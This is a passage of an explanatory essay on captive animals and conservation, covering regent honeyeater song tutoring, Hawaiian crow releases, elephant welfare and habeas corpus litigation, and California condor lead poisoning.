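In *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, Crates, Langmore and colleagues (2021) used public sightings and surveys of 1,367 sites to classify the songs of 146 wild males seen between 2015 and 2019. The two remaining breeding areas, the Blue Mountains and the Northern Tablelands, each had a typical song, but 27% of males sang something else.

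Eighteen males, or 12%, sang no regent honeyeater song and instead sounded like little wattlebirds, noisy friarbirds or one of six other species. Another 20 sang a version of the Blue Mountains song with half the syllables. Seven ornithologists classified a sample of recordings without knowing the researchers' answers, and agreed with them 89% of the time.

The males that sang other species' songs had fewer males of their own species within 1 km and within 50 km. At least four were more than 100 km from the nearest other known male.

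Atypical singers were also much less likely to have a mate. In the researchers' statistical model, their odds of being paired were about a tenth of a typical singer's (coefficient −2.27). If 80% of typical singers had mates, for example, about 29% of atypical singers would. Paired atypical singers were less likely to have a nest that reached the egg stage, mainly because few paired males with the clipped song got that far. Among pairs that nested, the male's song made no detectable difference to whether any young fledged.

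Some of the difference in pairing may arise because males that grew up without neighbours still live where females are scarce, and would struggle to find a mate whatever they sang. Scarcity is a weaker explanation for why males with the clipped song paired less often than males with the full song, because both lived in the same region. The wrong song does not always prevent pairing, since five of the 18 males that sang other species' songs paired and nested.

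The clipped song then rose from 5% of identified songs in 2015 to 91% in 2022, by which time researchers could no longer find a wild male singing the full Blue Mountains song, according to Appleby, Langmore and colleagues (2024) in *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity*. The older singers probably died and were replaced by young males that had mostly heard the clipped song. Adult males do not seem to have switched songs.

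The clipped song became less of a handicap as it spread, so a simpler song may work well enough once most of the population shares it. Between 2015 and 2019, only two of eight paired males that sang it nested, compared with 20 of 32 between 2020 and 2022. Females may have come to prefer the song they grew up with, or they may have had too few males to be choosy. Even in the later period, males with the clipped song nested less often than males with the most common songs had between 2015 and 2019, but the population had also become sparser, so the song may not be the cause.

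### A different song in the zoo

The zoo population began in 1995 with nestlings, which were too young to have learned the song. Keepers moved each later generation of young males into a shared aviary at about a month old, because their fathers became aggressive towards them. The young males spent the months when they were learning to sing mainly with each other. As adults, they sang a short song that resembled juvenile warbling, and in the 2021 study it was simpler than any song from the wild.

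Females in the zoo grew up hearing that song, and it seems to have shaped their preferences. In *Zoo-bred female birds prefer songs of zoo-bred males*, Appleby, Tripovich and colleagues played females the songs of zoo-bred males, wild males and another species from a speaker in an adjoining aviary. The females were no more likely to enter the aviary for one song than for another, but those that entered responded faster, came closer to the speaker and stayed longer when it played the zoo song.

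The result suggests that released birds might prefer each other to wild birds, although approaching a speaker is not the same as choosing a mate, and a lone female in a forest may accept a male she would have ignored in an aviary. Such a preference would defeat much of the purpose of releasing birds into a wild population short of females.

### Teaching the full song

In 2019 Taronga Zoo in Sydney took in two wild males that sang the full Blue Mountains song. Appleby, Langmore and colleagues used them as tutors over three breeding seasons at Taronga and its sister zoo in Dubbo, as they report in *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026). The researchers also tried recordings, which would have been far easier to supply than wild birds.

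The recordings came from 25 wild males. Speakers in the aviaries played them from sunrise to sunset, about once every 25 seconds during the hours when birds sing most. The researchers doubled the rate in the second season.

| Season | Teaching method | Young males per group | Young males that learned the song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | None | 9 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | Recordings only | 9 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | One live tutor | 13 | 0 |
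| 2021–22 | Recordings only | 4 or 5 | 0 |
| 2021–22 | One live tutor and recordings | 4 | 8 |
| 2022–23 | Live tutors in small groups | 4 or 5 | 19 |

To judge success, the researchers measured nine features of each bird's song and calculated how far it was from the average wild song. The calculation accounts for how much songs normally vary, so a small difference in length, for instance, counts for more if nearly all the songs are the same length. In the successful groups, the young males' songs were statistically indistinguishable from the wild ones.

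Birds that heard only recordings sang somewhat more complex songs than earlier zoo birds, but they did not reproduce the wild song. On the overall measure, their songs were no closer to it than those of untaught birds. They may have learned more from each other than from the recordings.

A live tutor was not enough in the first season either. The 13 young males practising around the adult overwhelmed him, and they often sang to each other. In the small groups, the tutor could dominate the feeders and interact with each pupil. The large group's tutor had also arrived late, after the oldest birds had gone two and a half months without one, so group size may not be the only reason the tutoring failed. The researchers had to work around a breeding programme and could not vary one condition at a time.

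The most useful result may be that males that had learned the song could teach it to others. Four of the eight males that learned it in the second season became tutors in the third, alongside the two wild males. By the end of the experiment, 42% of the zoo population's males sang the full song. The share has since passed half, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Critically Endangered Bird’s Song Was About to Disappear*. Tutoring continues, and Orange City Life's *Bid to restore lost birdsong given a boost* reports that 41 more chicks have hatched at Dubbo, about half of them males.

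The whole song tradition now descends from two birds, as a captive herd may descend from a few founders. Males taught only by live tutors sounded more like their own tutor than like the average wild male, so a tutor's quirks could spread. Keepers can check for this by comparing each generation's songs with the old recordings.

### Which song to teach

While the zoos were teaching the full song, it disappeared from the wild. Wild females that grew up with the clipped song may now find the full one unfamiliar, which could put tutored males at the same disadvantage that untutored males had.

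Appleby and colleagues acknowledge this risk but want to keep teaching the full song. They argue that retraining tutors every time the wild song changes would be impractical, because breeding and tutoring take years. They also think the clipped song may be a symptom of decline, and that released birds could teach the full song to young wild birds. As releases continue and wild birds become scarcer, zoo-bred males will make up more of the adults that a young male hears.

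The practical argument is good, but it is less certain that the full song would help the population recover, because the clipped song became less of a handicap as it spread. Part of the case for the full song is that people value it. Daniel Appleby, who led the tutoring study, says in The Star's *Teaching the tune of survival* that the traditional song has "some sort of intrinsic value", although he also stresses its importance for breeding.

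### Breeding after release

Nobody yet knows whether tutored males breed more successfully in the wild than untutored ones. The tutoring study did not follow the birds after release or test whether females that heard the full song while young came to prefer it.

In October 2025, the recovery team freed 69 zoo-bred birds in the Tomalpin Woodlands, north of Sydney, the largest release in New South Wales so far. Before the release, staff heard wild-type songs coming from the holding tents. By December one pair, apparently from that release, had started building a nest, but BirdLife Australia's *2025 Regent Honeyeater Community Update #1* (2025) mentions no young from the newly released birds.

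The newsletter describes the first known pairing of a zoo-bred male with a wild female. In all earlier pairings between zoo-bred and wild birds, the female had come from the zoo. The male, released in 2022, fledged two chicks with his partner in late 2025. He had been singing mostly wild-type song, which the team thinks he learned from wild birds after his release. If so, some males may be able to learn songs later than researchers had thought. The newsletter also reports that a wild male singing a mixture of wattlebird songs raised young in the woodland that season.

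These cases are encouraging, but they can't show how much song matters. The trees at Tomalpin flowered exceptionally well in 2025, so even a high breeding rate among the tutored birds would be hard to compare with earlier releases. Releasing tutored and untutored males together would be more informative, though few managers would want to withhold teaching that may help.

Results may also take years to appear. Of 14 birds released in 2023, seven were known to be alive five weeks later and none tried to breed that year, according to *Targeted nest predator management and zoo-bred supplementation*. A female from that year's release nested with a wild male in 2025, but both attempts failed, possibly because predators took the eggs or chicks. Better singing does not protect nests from predators or restore cleared woodland. The programme has released nearly 500 birds since it began, and fewer than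 300 honeyeaters remain in the wild, according to BirdLife Australia's *A record-breaking Regent Honeyeater release season* (2025).

### The Hawaiian crow

The last wild pair of Hawaiian crows, or ʻalalā, disappeared from Hawaiʻi Island in 2002, so zoos have no wild birds to teach the captive ones. The captive flock grew from nine founders to well over 100 birds, according to *Population Genomics and Structure of the Critically Endangered Mariana Crow (Corvus kubaryi)*.

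A 2017 comparison by Tanimoto, Hart and colleagues reported differences between the vocal repertoires of the former wild ʻalalā population and the captive one. Crows use calls to deal with rivals, mates and danger, so a changed repertoire could matter after release. No wild ʻalalā remain on which to test this.

Captive Hawaiian crows still have some skills, including tool use. In an experiment that Klump, Masuda and colleagues (2018) report in *Preliminary observations of tool-processing behaviour in Hawaiian crows Corvus hawaiiensis*, most captive adults spontaneously used sticks to reach food, and some made the tools themselves. The birds either work this out with little help or have kept passing it on in their aviaries. Using a stick also brings an immediate reward in an aviary, whereas a captive crow can live a long life without needing to avoid a hawk.

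Survival has been the main problem in returning captive-raised ʻalalā to the forest. In an early attempt, 21 of 27 young birds died and conservationists recaptured the other six, according to *Casting the Net Widely for Change in Animal Welfare*. They tried again on Hawaiʻi Island in 2016. The ʻio, a native hawk, preys on ʻalalā there, so staff added predator training, in which young crows see a hawk while hearing alarm calls, to teach them to link the hawk with danger before they meet one in the forest.

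The training did not secure a lasting population. After five years of releases, researchers took the surviving birds back into captivity, leaving the species extinct in the wild again, according to Howzit Kohala's *How Scientists Are Pivoting In Their Quest To Save Hawaii's Crows*. The training may still have helped. A crow that has learned to avoid hawks may fail to find enough food or shelter, and the birds might have done even worse without training.

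The remaining ʻalalā, if kept in aviaries, were expected to "continue to lose their wild traits", according to an environmental assessment quoted in Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Critically Endangered Crow Is Soaring In Maui Forests* (2026). Conservationists therefore turned to Maui, which has no resident ʻio and has native fruits that the crows ate on Hawaiʻi Island. In November 2024 they released five young birds in the Kīpahulu Forest Reserve, the first attempt outside Hawaiʻi Island, according to Hawaii DLNR's *HISTORIC FIRST RELEASE OF ʻALALĀ IN EAST MAUI* (2024).

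The team chose birds with good social skills, breeding potential and a tendency to avoid predators. The crows spent several weeks in outdoor aviaries on Maui and still received food after their release. Unlike earlier ʻalalā releases, this one used GPS transmitters and automated feeders, according to The Maui News' *Bred in captivity, five alala adapt to life in the wild* (2025). The first goal was survival, and a breeding population would come later, according to Scientific American's *Hawaiian ‘Soul Guide’ Crow Returns to the Wild in Conservation Win*.

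All five ʻalalā were healthy after five months. In November 2025 the team brought a male and a female to the same forest aviary to join them, according to Hawaii DLNR's *TWO ʻALALĀ ADDED TO WILD FLOCK ON MAUI* (2025). Nearly two years after the first release, the original group was adapting to the forest and using native plants, according to Hawaii Magazine's *Voices of the Forest*.

That is a much better start than the early release, but it comes from a few hand-picked birds in a place without their main native predator. It does not show whether ʻalalā could now live on Hawaiʻi Island, where they evolved.

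Official accounts often describe the Maui birds' behaviour as instinctive. Aarona and Masuda (2026), in *ECHOS of KŪPUNA*, write of helping the birds remember "what their bones have always known". Some behaviour, such as probing for food, may be instinctive. But if young crows used to learn their calls, feeding places or responses to hawks from older crows, returning them to a forest will not alone restore that knowledge.

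### What a teacher can pass on

People can restore an animal culture while a living teacher or a good record remains, but a record alone may not be enough. Researchers knew from recordings what the honeyeaters' song should sound like, but young birds needed a living teacher to learn it. Other species may do better, since wild savannah sparrows have learned songs from loudspeakers. In captive zebra finches whose ancestors had never heard an adult tutor, a wild-type song re-emerged within four generations. The honeyeaters' zoo song had shown no such recovery by the time tutoring began, 25 years after the population was founded.

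Even successful teaching may restore only the part of a culture that someone chose to teach. The zoos revived one song from one region because their two wild males sang it. Recordings made in the Blue Mountains between 1986 and 2011 contain longer songs with more syllables, closer to those of the Northern Tablelands. The "traditional" song is therefore the one that was common there in the late 2010s, after the species had lost some of its song variety. Older honeyeaters may also help younger ones learn where to find nectar or how to respond to predators, and an aviary tutor cannot demonstrate much of that.

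Wild flocks can teach captive-bred birds things that keepers have not thought to teach. Crates and colleagues suggest releasing zoo-bred birds as juveniles, so that they can join wild flocks after the breeding season and learn about movements and predators as well as song. This approach seems to have helped save the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species. It works only while experienced wild birds remain to follow, which is a reason to start releases before the wild population collapses.

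The ʻalalā no longer have that chance. Keepers can teach a young crow to fear hawks because they know hawks kill crows, but they cannot teach habits that nobody recorded before 2002. The first five birds on Maui may now be able to show newcomers where to find food and shelter, but they will have worked out much of what they pass on by themselves, in a forest where none of their known ancestors lived.

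## The welfare of elephants in zoos

Keepers hope to return honeyeaters and crows to the wild, but few zoo elephants will ever leave captivity, so how well they live there matters most. About a thousand Asian elephants live in zoos, and a quarter of the species' remaining members are captive in their native countries, according to *Causes and Correlates of Calf Mortality in Captive Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*.

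### How researchers measure welfare

Researchers can't observe an elephant's welfare directly, so they infer it from several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead. Deaths are the easiest to count. If animals die young, something is probably wrong, but a long life isn't necessarily healthy or pleasant. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* compared 305 zoo penguins with 1,895 wild ones and found that the median lifespan was nearly 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild. Yet the zoo birds aged faster, judging by chemical marks on DNA that change with age.

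Veterinary examinations can detect arthritis or diseased feet, but not boredom or loneliness. Researchers can measure traces of stress hormones in dung without handling the elephant. But these hormones can rise with excitement as well as fear, so a high reading is hard to interpret by itself.

In a preference test, researchers let an animal choose, for example, between two floors or two companions. They can also measure how much it wants one option by making it work for access, perhaps by pushing a heavier and heavier door. These tests are the closest researchers come to asking an animal what it wants, but they only compare the options on offer, so an elephant that has lived in one enclosure since infancy cannot express a preference for a forest it doesn't remember.

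Another common measure is stereotypic behaviour, repeated movement with no apparent function. In elephants it usually means swaying, weaving or pacing.

Assessors can use the Five Domains model to organise this evidence. They consider an animal's nutrition, physical surroundings, health, and interactions with other animals and people, and from these they infer the fifth domain, its mental state. An arthritic elephant that lives alone might do well on nutrition but badly on health and company, and an assessor would infer pain and loneliness. The model makes it harder to overlook a problem, but assessors cannot use it to determine how far good food makes up for a lack of company.

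### Survival in zoos, Amboseli and timber camps

In 2008 the zoologist Ros Clubb and colleagues compared female elephants in European zoos with wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park and Asian elephants that haul logs in Myanmar. In both species, the zoo elephants tended to die younger, even though they had vets and regular meals and faced neither drought nor hard labour.

Amboseli's elephants are well protected, which makes them a more useful standard than a heavily poached herd for judging whether zoos let elephants live as long as they can. Zoos would have looked much better in a comparison with a poached herd, but the result would mainly have reflected how many elephants poachers kill.

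The timber elephants are a stranger benchmark because they work under human control but forage in the forest at night, and their handlers tame them at about four years old. According to *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants*, the risk of death rises by 55% for males and 66% for females between the ages of three and four. Amboseli's calves show no such peak. Zoo calves do not go through this taming, so they should have an advantage over timber calves.

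Another bias works in the opposite direction. Many timber elephants were born in the wild, and capture raises their risk of death. *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants* suggests that only the most robust captured animals may reach old age. Older timber elephants may therefore be hardier than average, which would make zoo elephants of the same age look worse.

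Elephants live for decades, so any study of their full lifespans in zoos includes animals that grew up under old standards of care. The 2008 comparison is good evidence that zoos had failed to keep elephants alive as long as they can live, but weaker evidence of how long a calf born in a zoo today will live.

### Stereotypic behaviour in North American zoos

Greco, Meehan and colleagues (2016) conducted the largest study of stereotypic behaviour in zoo elephants, *The Days and Nights of Zoo Elephants*. They invited 68 accredited North American zoos to take part, and 39 agreed. They randomly selected 74 females and 15 males from the adults without chronic illness at these zoos. Zoo staff who did not look after the elephants filmed each one for about 12 hours in winter and 12 in summer. One researcher also watched 32 of the elephants at night with night-vision equipment.

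Every five minutes, observers recorded what each elephant was doing. They counted a movement as stereotypic if the elephant repeated it at least three times in a row. The percentages below exclude time spent resting.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Asian elephants that showed the behaviour | 41 of 42 | 13 of 13 |
| African elephants that showed the behaviour | 35 of 47 | 9 of 19 |
| Average share of active time, Asian | 21.4% | 35% |
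| Average share of active time, African | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Average share of active time, all | 15.5% | 24.8% |

The elephants spent more of their active time on stereotypic movements than on anything except feeding. One animal spent 68% of its active day on them, and another spent 74% of its active night. Some later summaries understate how common the behaviour is. Almost all the Asian elephants did it, but *Commonalities in Management and Husbandry Factors Important for Health and Welfare* reports that nearly a quarter of those in North America did it by day, which seems to be the share of their active time they spent on it.

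To find out which elephants were most affected, Greco and colleagues tested 41 possible factors by day and 22 by night in a statistical model of this form:

log(expected rate) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, such as the number of times an elephant has moved between zoos, and each b measures its effect when the other factors stay the same. Raising x by one multiplies the expected rate by e^b. For moves between zoos, b was 0.161 during the day, so each extra move was associated with a 17.5% higher rate (e^0.161 ≈ 1.175), and three extra moves with a rate about 62% higher (1.175³). The elephants had moved 3.3 times on average, and one had moved ten times.

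The rate also rose with time spent alone. The coefficient (b) was 0.009 per percentage point, so an elephant that was always alone by day would have about 2.5 times the rate of one that never was (e^0.9). Elephants that spent ten percentage points more of their time with young elephants had a rate about 15% lower. At night, rates were lower for elephants in larger groups and for those that could choose between being indoors and outdoors.

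Neither final model included enclosure size, although it had predicted the behaviour in earlier steps. This is not a good reason to keep elephants in small enclosures. Large family groups need space, so some of the benefit of a bigger enclosure may come from having room for more companions.

Elephants also had lower rates of repetitive behavior such as swaying if keepers spent more of the day training, exercising or washing them. The researchers filmed only outside those sessions, so the lower rates were not simply due to the elephants having less time to sway. They suspect that a good relationship with a keeper reduces stress. If so, more human control over an elephant's day can go with better welfare, at least for an animal that has little else to do.

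These are all correlations. A zoo may separate an elephant that is already disturbed, or transfer one that fights with its companions. With so many factors tested, some of the correlations may be due to chance, especially among the 32 elephants watched at night. The findings about companionship are the most believable, because isolation is associated with stereotypic behaviour in many other social species.

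### What swaying shows about an elephant

Stereotypic behaviour tends to develop when animals cannot do what they are strongly motivated to do, and it can involve lasting changes in the brain. An elephant may therefore keep swaying long after its conditions improve, as *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare* notes. Greco and colleagues found that individual elephants' rates of stereotypic behaviour were consistent across seasons and between day and night. They suggest that Asian elephants may sway more than African elephants because many spent their early years in circuses or working camps, though the two species may also differ genetically.

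Swaying may also help an elephant cope by calming it or relieving boredom. If so, an elephant that sways in a bare barn may be better off than one that stands motionless in the same barn. Among the mice that Lacy and colleagues bred, those that did more backflips, another repetitive behaviour, also reproduced better. Preventing an elephant from swaying without improving its conditions could make its life worse.

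A high rate of swaying across a population is strong evidence that something has gone wrong in these elephants' lives. But it is hard to tell from how much one elephant sways whether its present home is at fault. Researchers can learn more by following the same elephant over time to see whether it sways less after it gains a companion or access to the outdoors.

### Which species cope with captivity

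Some species seem to cope with captivity better than others. In 2003 Clubb and the biologist Georgia Mason found that captive carnivores that range widely in the wild, such as polar bears, paced more and lost more of their young than those with small ranges. Zoos can hide food or build climbing frames, but they can't give a polar bear anything like its natural range.

Most mammals, however, live longer in zoos than in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 species and found that 84% of them lived longer in zoos. The benefit was greatest for species that breed fast and have short lives.

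The two findings are compatible because Clubb and Mason compared captive species with each other, while Tidière and colleagues compared zoo animals with wild members of their own species. A bear can pace all day and still outlive its wild relatives. The average is also a poor guide to elephants, which breed slowly and live long. Zoos protect small mammals from the predators and hunger that kill most of them in the wild, but a healthy adult elephant has few predators.

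If wide-ranging species suffer more in captivity, zoos could improve welfare a lot by keeping fewer of them. The Bronx Zoo in New York decided in 2006 to acquire no more elephants and eventually to stop keeping them. It still had an elephant named Happy.

### Happy and the right to liberty

Happy, an elephant born in the wild in Asia, came to the Bronx Zoo in 1977. Two other elephants later injured her companion so badly that the zoo put it down, and her next companion developed liver disease. From 2006 Happy lived apart from other elephants, though she could touch one of them through a barrier.

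In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that seeks legal rights for some animals, asked a court to send the elephant Happy from her zoo to a sanctuary. It used habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court can make a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The group complained that Happy had too little company, but did not otherwise accuse the zoo of cruelty or claim that it had broken any welfare law. It argued that an animal as intelligent and self-directed as an elephant has a right to liberty. According to Fahey (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, the group had stated outright in earlier petitions for two chimpanzees that it was not asking for better welfare and that the detention itself was unlawful.

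New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bronx Zoo elephant named Happy isn’t a person, court rules* (2022). In the majority opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, DiFiore (2022) wrote that habeas corpus protects people because they are human, and that intelligence does not qualify an animal for it. She added that animals cannot take on legal duties in return for rights. Because the petition asked for Happy to be moved from one enclosure to another, DiFiore took it as an admission that Happy had no right to be free. She also warned that a ruling for Happy could disrupt farming, medical research and pet ownership, and thought the legislature should make any change.

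Judge Rowan Wilson dissented. He pointed out that courts had used the writ to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, and to move children from one guardian to another. He wanted a hearing at which a judge would weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her. She might well have lost, because the zoo's experts considered her healthy and believed a move would endanger her. Wilson, citing the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, considered how confinement affects an elephant's own way of life.

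Judge Jenny Rivera would have ordered the transfer without another hearing. She wrote that "a gilded cage is still a cage" and argued that the quality of the zoo's care could not justify the confinement.

The dissents appeal to different values. Wilson's hearing would have depended largely on whether Happy was suffering, which hormone tests and records of her behaviour could help establish. Rivera's argument would apply even to a healthy and contented elephant, but it fits awkwardly with the remedy, since a sanctuary also has fences. She is more persuasive against the majority, whose claim that humans have this right because they are human does not explain why an elephant should lack it. DiFiore fairly asked in return where the right would stop, given that farmers confine pigs and cows far more tightly than the zoo confined Happy.

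### Later rulings

The same group lost again in Colorado, where it had petitioned on behalf of five elderly African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), all six participating justices of the Colorado Supreme Court agreed that the state's habeas corpus law covers only a "person", and that legislators would have mentioned animals if they had meant to include them. The court added that its decision "does not turn on our regard for these majestic animals", as quoted by CBN.

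The trial court had taken the group's factual claims as true, as the rules require at that stage, and acknowledged that if those claims were true, the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. The elephants still lost because the zoo was breaking no law. The court also found that the group had not shown it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them. One of the five elephants, Kimba, has since died (Holt, 2026, *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant*).

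Other courts have followed. *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Michigan's Supreme Court declined to hear a case about zoo chimpanzees, although one justice wanted to take it. In October 2026, a Pennsylvania appeals court rejected a petition for five elephants owned by the Pittsburgh Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) calls the elephants chattels, or movable property, and states that chattels have no right to habeas corpus. The opinion is not binding precedent.

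Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The case was still undecided when Ladao (2026) reported on it in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. Both elephants were born in the wild and have spent decades in a 1.5-acre enclosure, according to McKay (2026) in *Hawaii’s Highest Court Agrees To Hear Elephants’ Bid for Freedom*. Fahey, a retired judge of the court that ruled against the elephant Happy, has urged the Hawaiʻi justices to give the two at least a hearing. He argues that an animal's right to liberty should depend on its capacity to direct its own life, not on whether it can bear legal duties.

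## The California condor and permanent management

The California condor, a vulture with a wingspan of almost three metres, is the largest land bird in North America. It eats dead animals, can live for 60 years or more, and usually lays one egg every two years. Because condors breed so slowly, the population depends mainly on adults surviving.

Poisoning, shooting, egg collecting and habitat loss contributed to the condor's decline, according to *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild* (Graham, 2026). By 1982 only 22 were left. Conservationists caught the last wild one in 1987, which brought the captive flock to 27 (Green, Hunt and colleagues, 2008). They began releasing captive-bred birds in 1992.

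At the end of 2025 there were 607 condors, 392 of them free-flying and 215 captive, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *2025 California Condor Population Status* (2026). A later count, reported by the local news site BenitoLink, gave 381 free-flying birds. The official figures for 2025 show how much each flock relied on releases:

| Flock | Free-flying birds, end of 2025 | Fledged in the wild | Released | Died |
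|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central California | 117 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Southern California | 99 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Arizona and Utah | 98 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Baja California, Mexico | 53 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pacific Northwest | 25 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Too few condors fledge in the wild to replace those that die. From 2023 to 2025, 50 young condors fledged in the wild and 123 free-flying birds died. Avian influenza caused 21 of those deaths, but even without them, wild chicks would have replaced only about half of the losses. Zoos and other breeding centres supplied another 129 birds over the same period.

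### Keeping free-flying condors alive

Lead poisoning is the main cause of death among free-flying condors. It has killed 161 since 1992, half of those whose cause of death is known. Hunters often leave a deer's guts where they shot it, and ranchers may leave a whole pig or ground squirrel. Lead bullets break into fragments, which a condor can swallow as it feeds on these remains.

Biologists in California tag every free-flying condor, fit most with transmitters, and try to locate each one almost every day. They put out lead-free carcasses, which also make the birds easier to catch. Once or twice a year they try to trap the whole population for blood tests and health checks. Birds with dangerous lead levels usually go to a zoo for chelation therapy, in which a drug binds the lead so the body can excrete it. Young condors learn to avoid power poles before they are released.

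Avian influenza killed about a fifth of the Arizona and Utah flock in 2023, which added vaccination to the work of managing condors. Vets tested a vaccine on black vultures and condors, and by October 2024 they had vaccinated 207 condors, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Final California condor HPAI Incident Command report* (2024). Two captive birds reacted badly but recovered.

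### What happens if the work stops

*Lead poisoning and the deceptive recovery of the critically endangered California condor* (2012), by the toxicologist Myra Finkelstein and her colleagues, examined how far the recovery depended on this work. It used 1,154 blood samples taken from 150 Californian condors between 1997 and 2010. Each year, about 30% of samples contained at least 200 nanograms of lead per millilitre, enough to cause a drop of more than 60% in the activity of an enzyme that helps make haemoglobin. About 20% of the free-flying birds had at least 450, the level at which they needed treatment. Over the whole period, 48% of the birds tested needed treatment at least once, according to Live Science's *Lead Poisoning 'Epidemic' Keeps Condors From Bouncing Back* (2012).

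The researchers traced the lead by its isotopes, atoms of different mass whose proportions vary between sources. Lead in captive birds awaiting release matched the background lead in California's environment. Lead in most free-flying birds matched ammunition, and birds with more lead in their blood were more likely to show this match.

Very few contaminated carcasses are enough to cause this. If a share p of carcasses contains lead, and a condor feeds on n of them, its chance of encountering lead at least once is

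1 − (1 − p)^n

Finkelstein's team calculated that if only 0.5% of carcasses contained lead, each condor would have an 85–98% chance of exposure over ten years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Lead poisoning blocks recovery of California condor population*. If each carcass carries an independent 0.5% chance of containing lead, that range corresponds to feeding on roughly 38 to 78 carcasses a year.

The team then modelled the population under less management. If releases stopped but treatment continued, the population would take 1,800 years to reach the goal of 150 free-flying birds in California. If treatment also stopped, it would shrink by 2–12% a year and fall to 22 birds within 11 to 61 years. The range is wide because nobody knows how many poisoned birds would die untreated. One of the researchers, who had recently retired as head of the recovery programme, estimated its cost at about $5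 million a year.

Later projections also suggest that the population would shrink if releases ended. Marcot, Schumaker and D'Elia (2025), in *Response of California condor populations to reintroductions, reinforcements, and reductions*, simulated California's condors over 25 years, starting from about 200 birds of both sexes. The model predicted 259 females if releases and lead exposure stayed the same, 49 if releases stopped, and 569 if releases increased and lead exposure was eliminated.

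### Lead ammunition bans

California banned lead ammunition for most hunting in the condor's range in 2008, and for shooting any wildlife in the state in 2019. Yet the share of sampled condors with some degree of lead poisoning rose from 28% before the 2019 ban to 42% after it, according to National Geographic's *California’s endangered condors have a surprising new foe* (2026).

Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach for endangered species* that the bans had helped. They combined 3,179 blood samples with almost daily observations of the condors between 1996 and 2023 and with hunters' reports of the deer and wild pigs they had shot. Once they accounted for changes in condor and hunter behavior, they found less lead in the birds' blood after the bans than before.

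One change was that the condors had become wilder. Visits to feeding stations fell by 52% in the central flock and 85% in the southern flock, and the birds spent less time near their release sites. In the southern flock, these shifts explained essentially all of the rise in lead exposure. Managers had wanted condors to find their own food, but doing so exposed the birds to more lead.

The other change was that people shot more wild pigs, which mattered most in the central flock. Over the study, the association between each reported pig kill and the lead in condors' blood became about seven times as strong. A sevenfold increase in the lead in each dead pig is implausible, so Bakker and colleagues suspect that people are killing many pigs that do not appear in the hunting reports. They could not test this directly because they lacked reliable records of pig culling before 2017.

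Deer hunting, by contrast, may now help the southern flock. Since 2019, condors there have had less lead in their blood when there was more deer hunting, perhaps because hunters leave enough lead-free remains to replace riskier food. The condors also had less lead when conservation groups had spoken to more hunters and given away more lead-free ammunition.

The evidence for the bans depends on a statistical adjustment, but it is stronger than a simple comparison between states, which gives opposite results in different periods. From 2018 to 2020, 11% of California's condors died each year, excluding deaths in a 2020 wildfire, compared with 6% in Arizona and Utah, which have no such ban. From 2023 to 2025, the annual rate was 7% in California and about 15% in Arizona and Utah, excluding the influenza deaths.

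The Mexican flock is a better guide to how condors would fare without lead poisoning. It has had almost no lead deaths, and without releases it would grow by 1.7% a year, while California's condors would decline by 2.9%. At those rates, over 25 years the Mexican flock would grow by about half (1.017²⁵ ≈ 1.52) and the Californian population would shrink by about half (0.971²⁵ ≈ 0.48).

### Dependence that can end

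The condor is one of many conservation-reliant species, which would decline again if people stopped managing them. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010) reviewed the recovery plans for species listed under the US Endangered Species Act and concluded that 84% were conservation-reliant. The law was based on the assumption that a species would no longer need help once it met its recovery goals. The estimate is based on the recovery plans, not on trials in which managers stopped work, so some of these species may need less help than expected.

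Managers may have to control predators, maintain habitat, limit pollution or keep adding captive-bred animals. Kirtland's warbler, an American songbird, nests among young jack pines, which foresters have to keep replanting. People also have to trap cowbirds, which otherwise lay eggs in the warbler's nests.

*Practical models to guide the transition of California condors* (Bakker, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) cites the warbler and the black-footed ferret as species that will probably need permanent management. The condor's dependence on management could end if hunters and ranchers switched to lead-free ammunition. The peregrine falcon recovered in a similar way after the threat from DDT eased.

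Reducing lead deaths also becomes more valuable as a flock grows, because safer food protects every bird in it. In a flock of 100, cutting the yearly risk of death from lead by one percentage point increases growth as much as releasing two or three extra young condors a year. In a flock of 300, it has the same effect as releasing about seven.

Even without lead, condors might need occasional help. A wildfire killed 12 in California in 2020, more than a tenth of the central flock, and influenza killed more in Arizona three years later. A flock that loses 20% of its birds has to grow by 25% to recover, which would take about 13 years at the Mexican flock's growth rate of 1.7% a year. If such disasters happened more often than that, the flock would decline in the long term unless people resumed releases. Keeping the flocks far apart reduces the risk that one disaster will hit them all.

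### Measuring recovery

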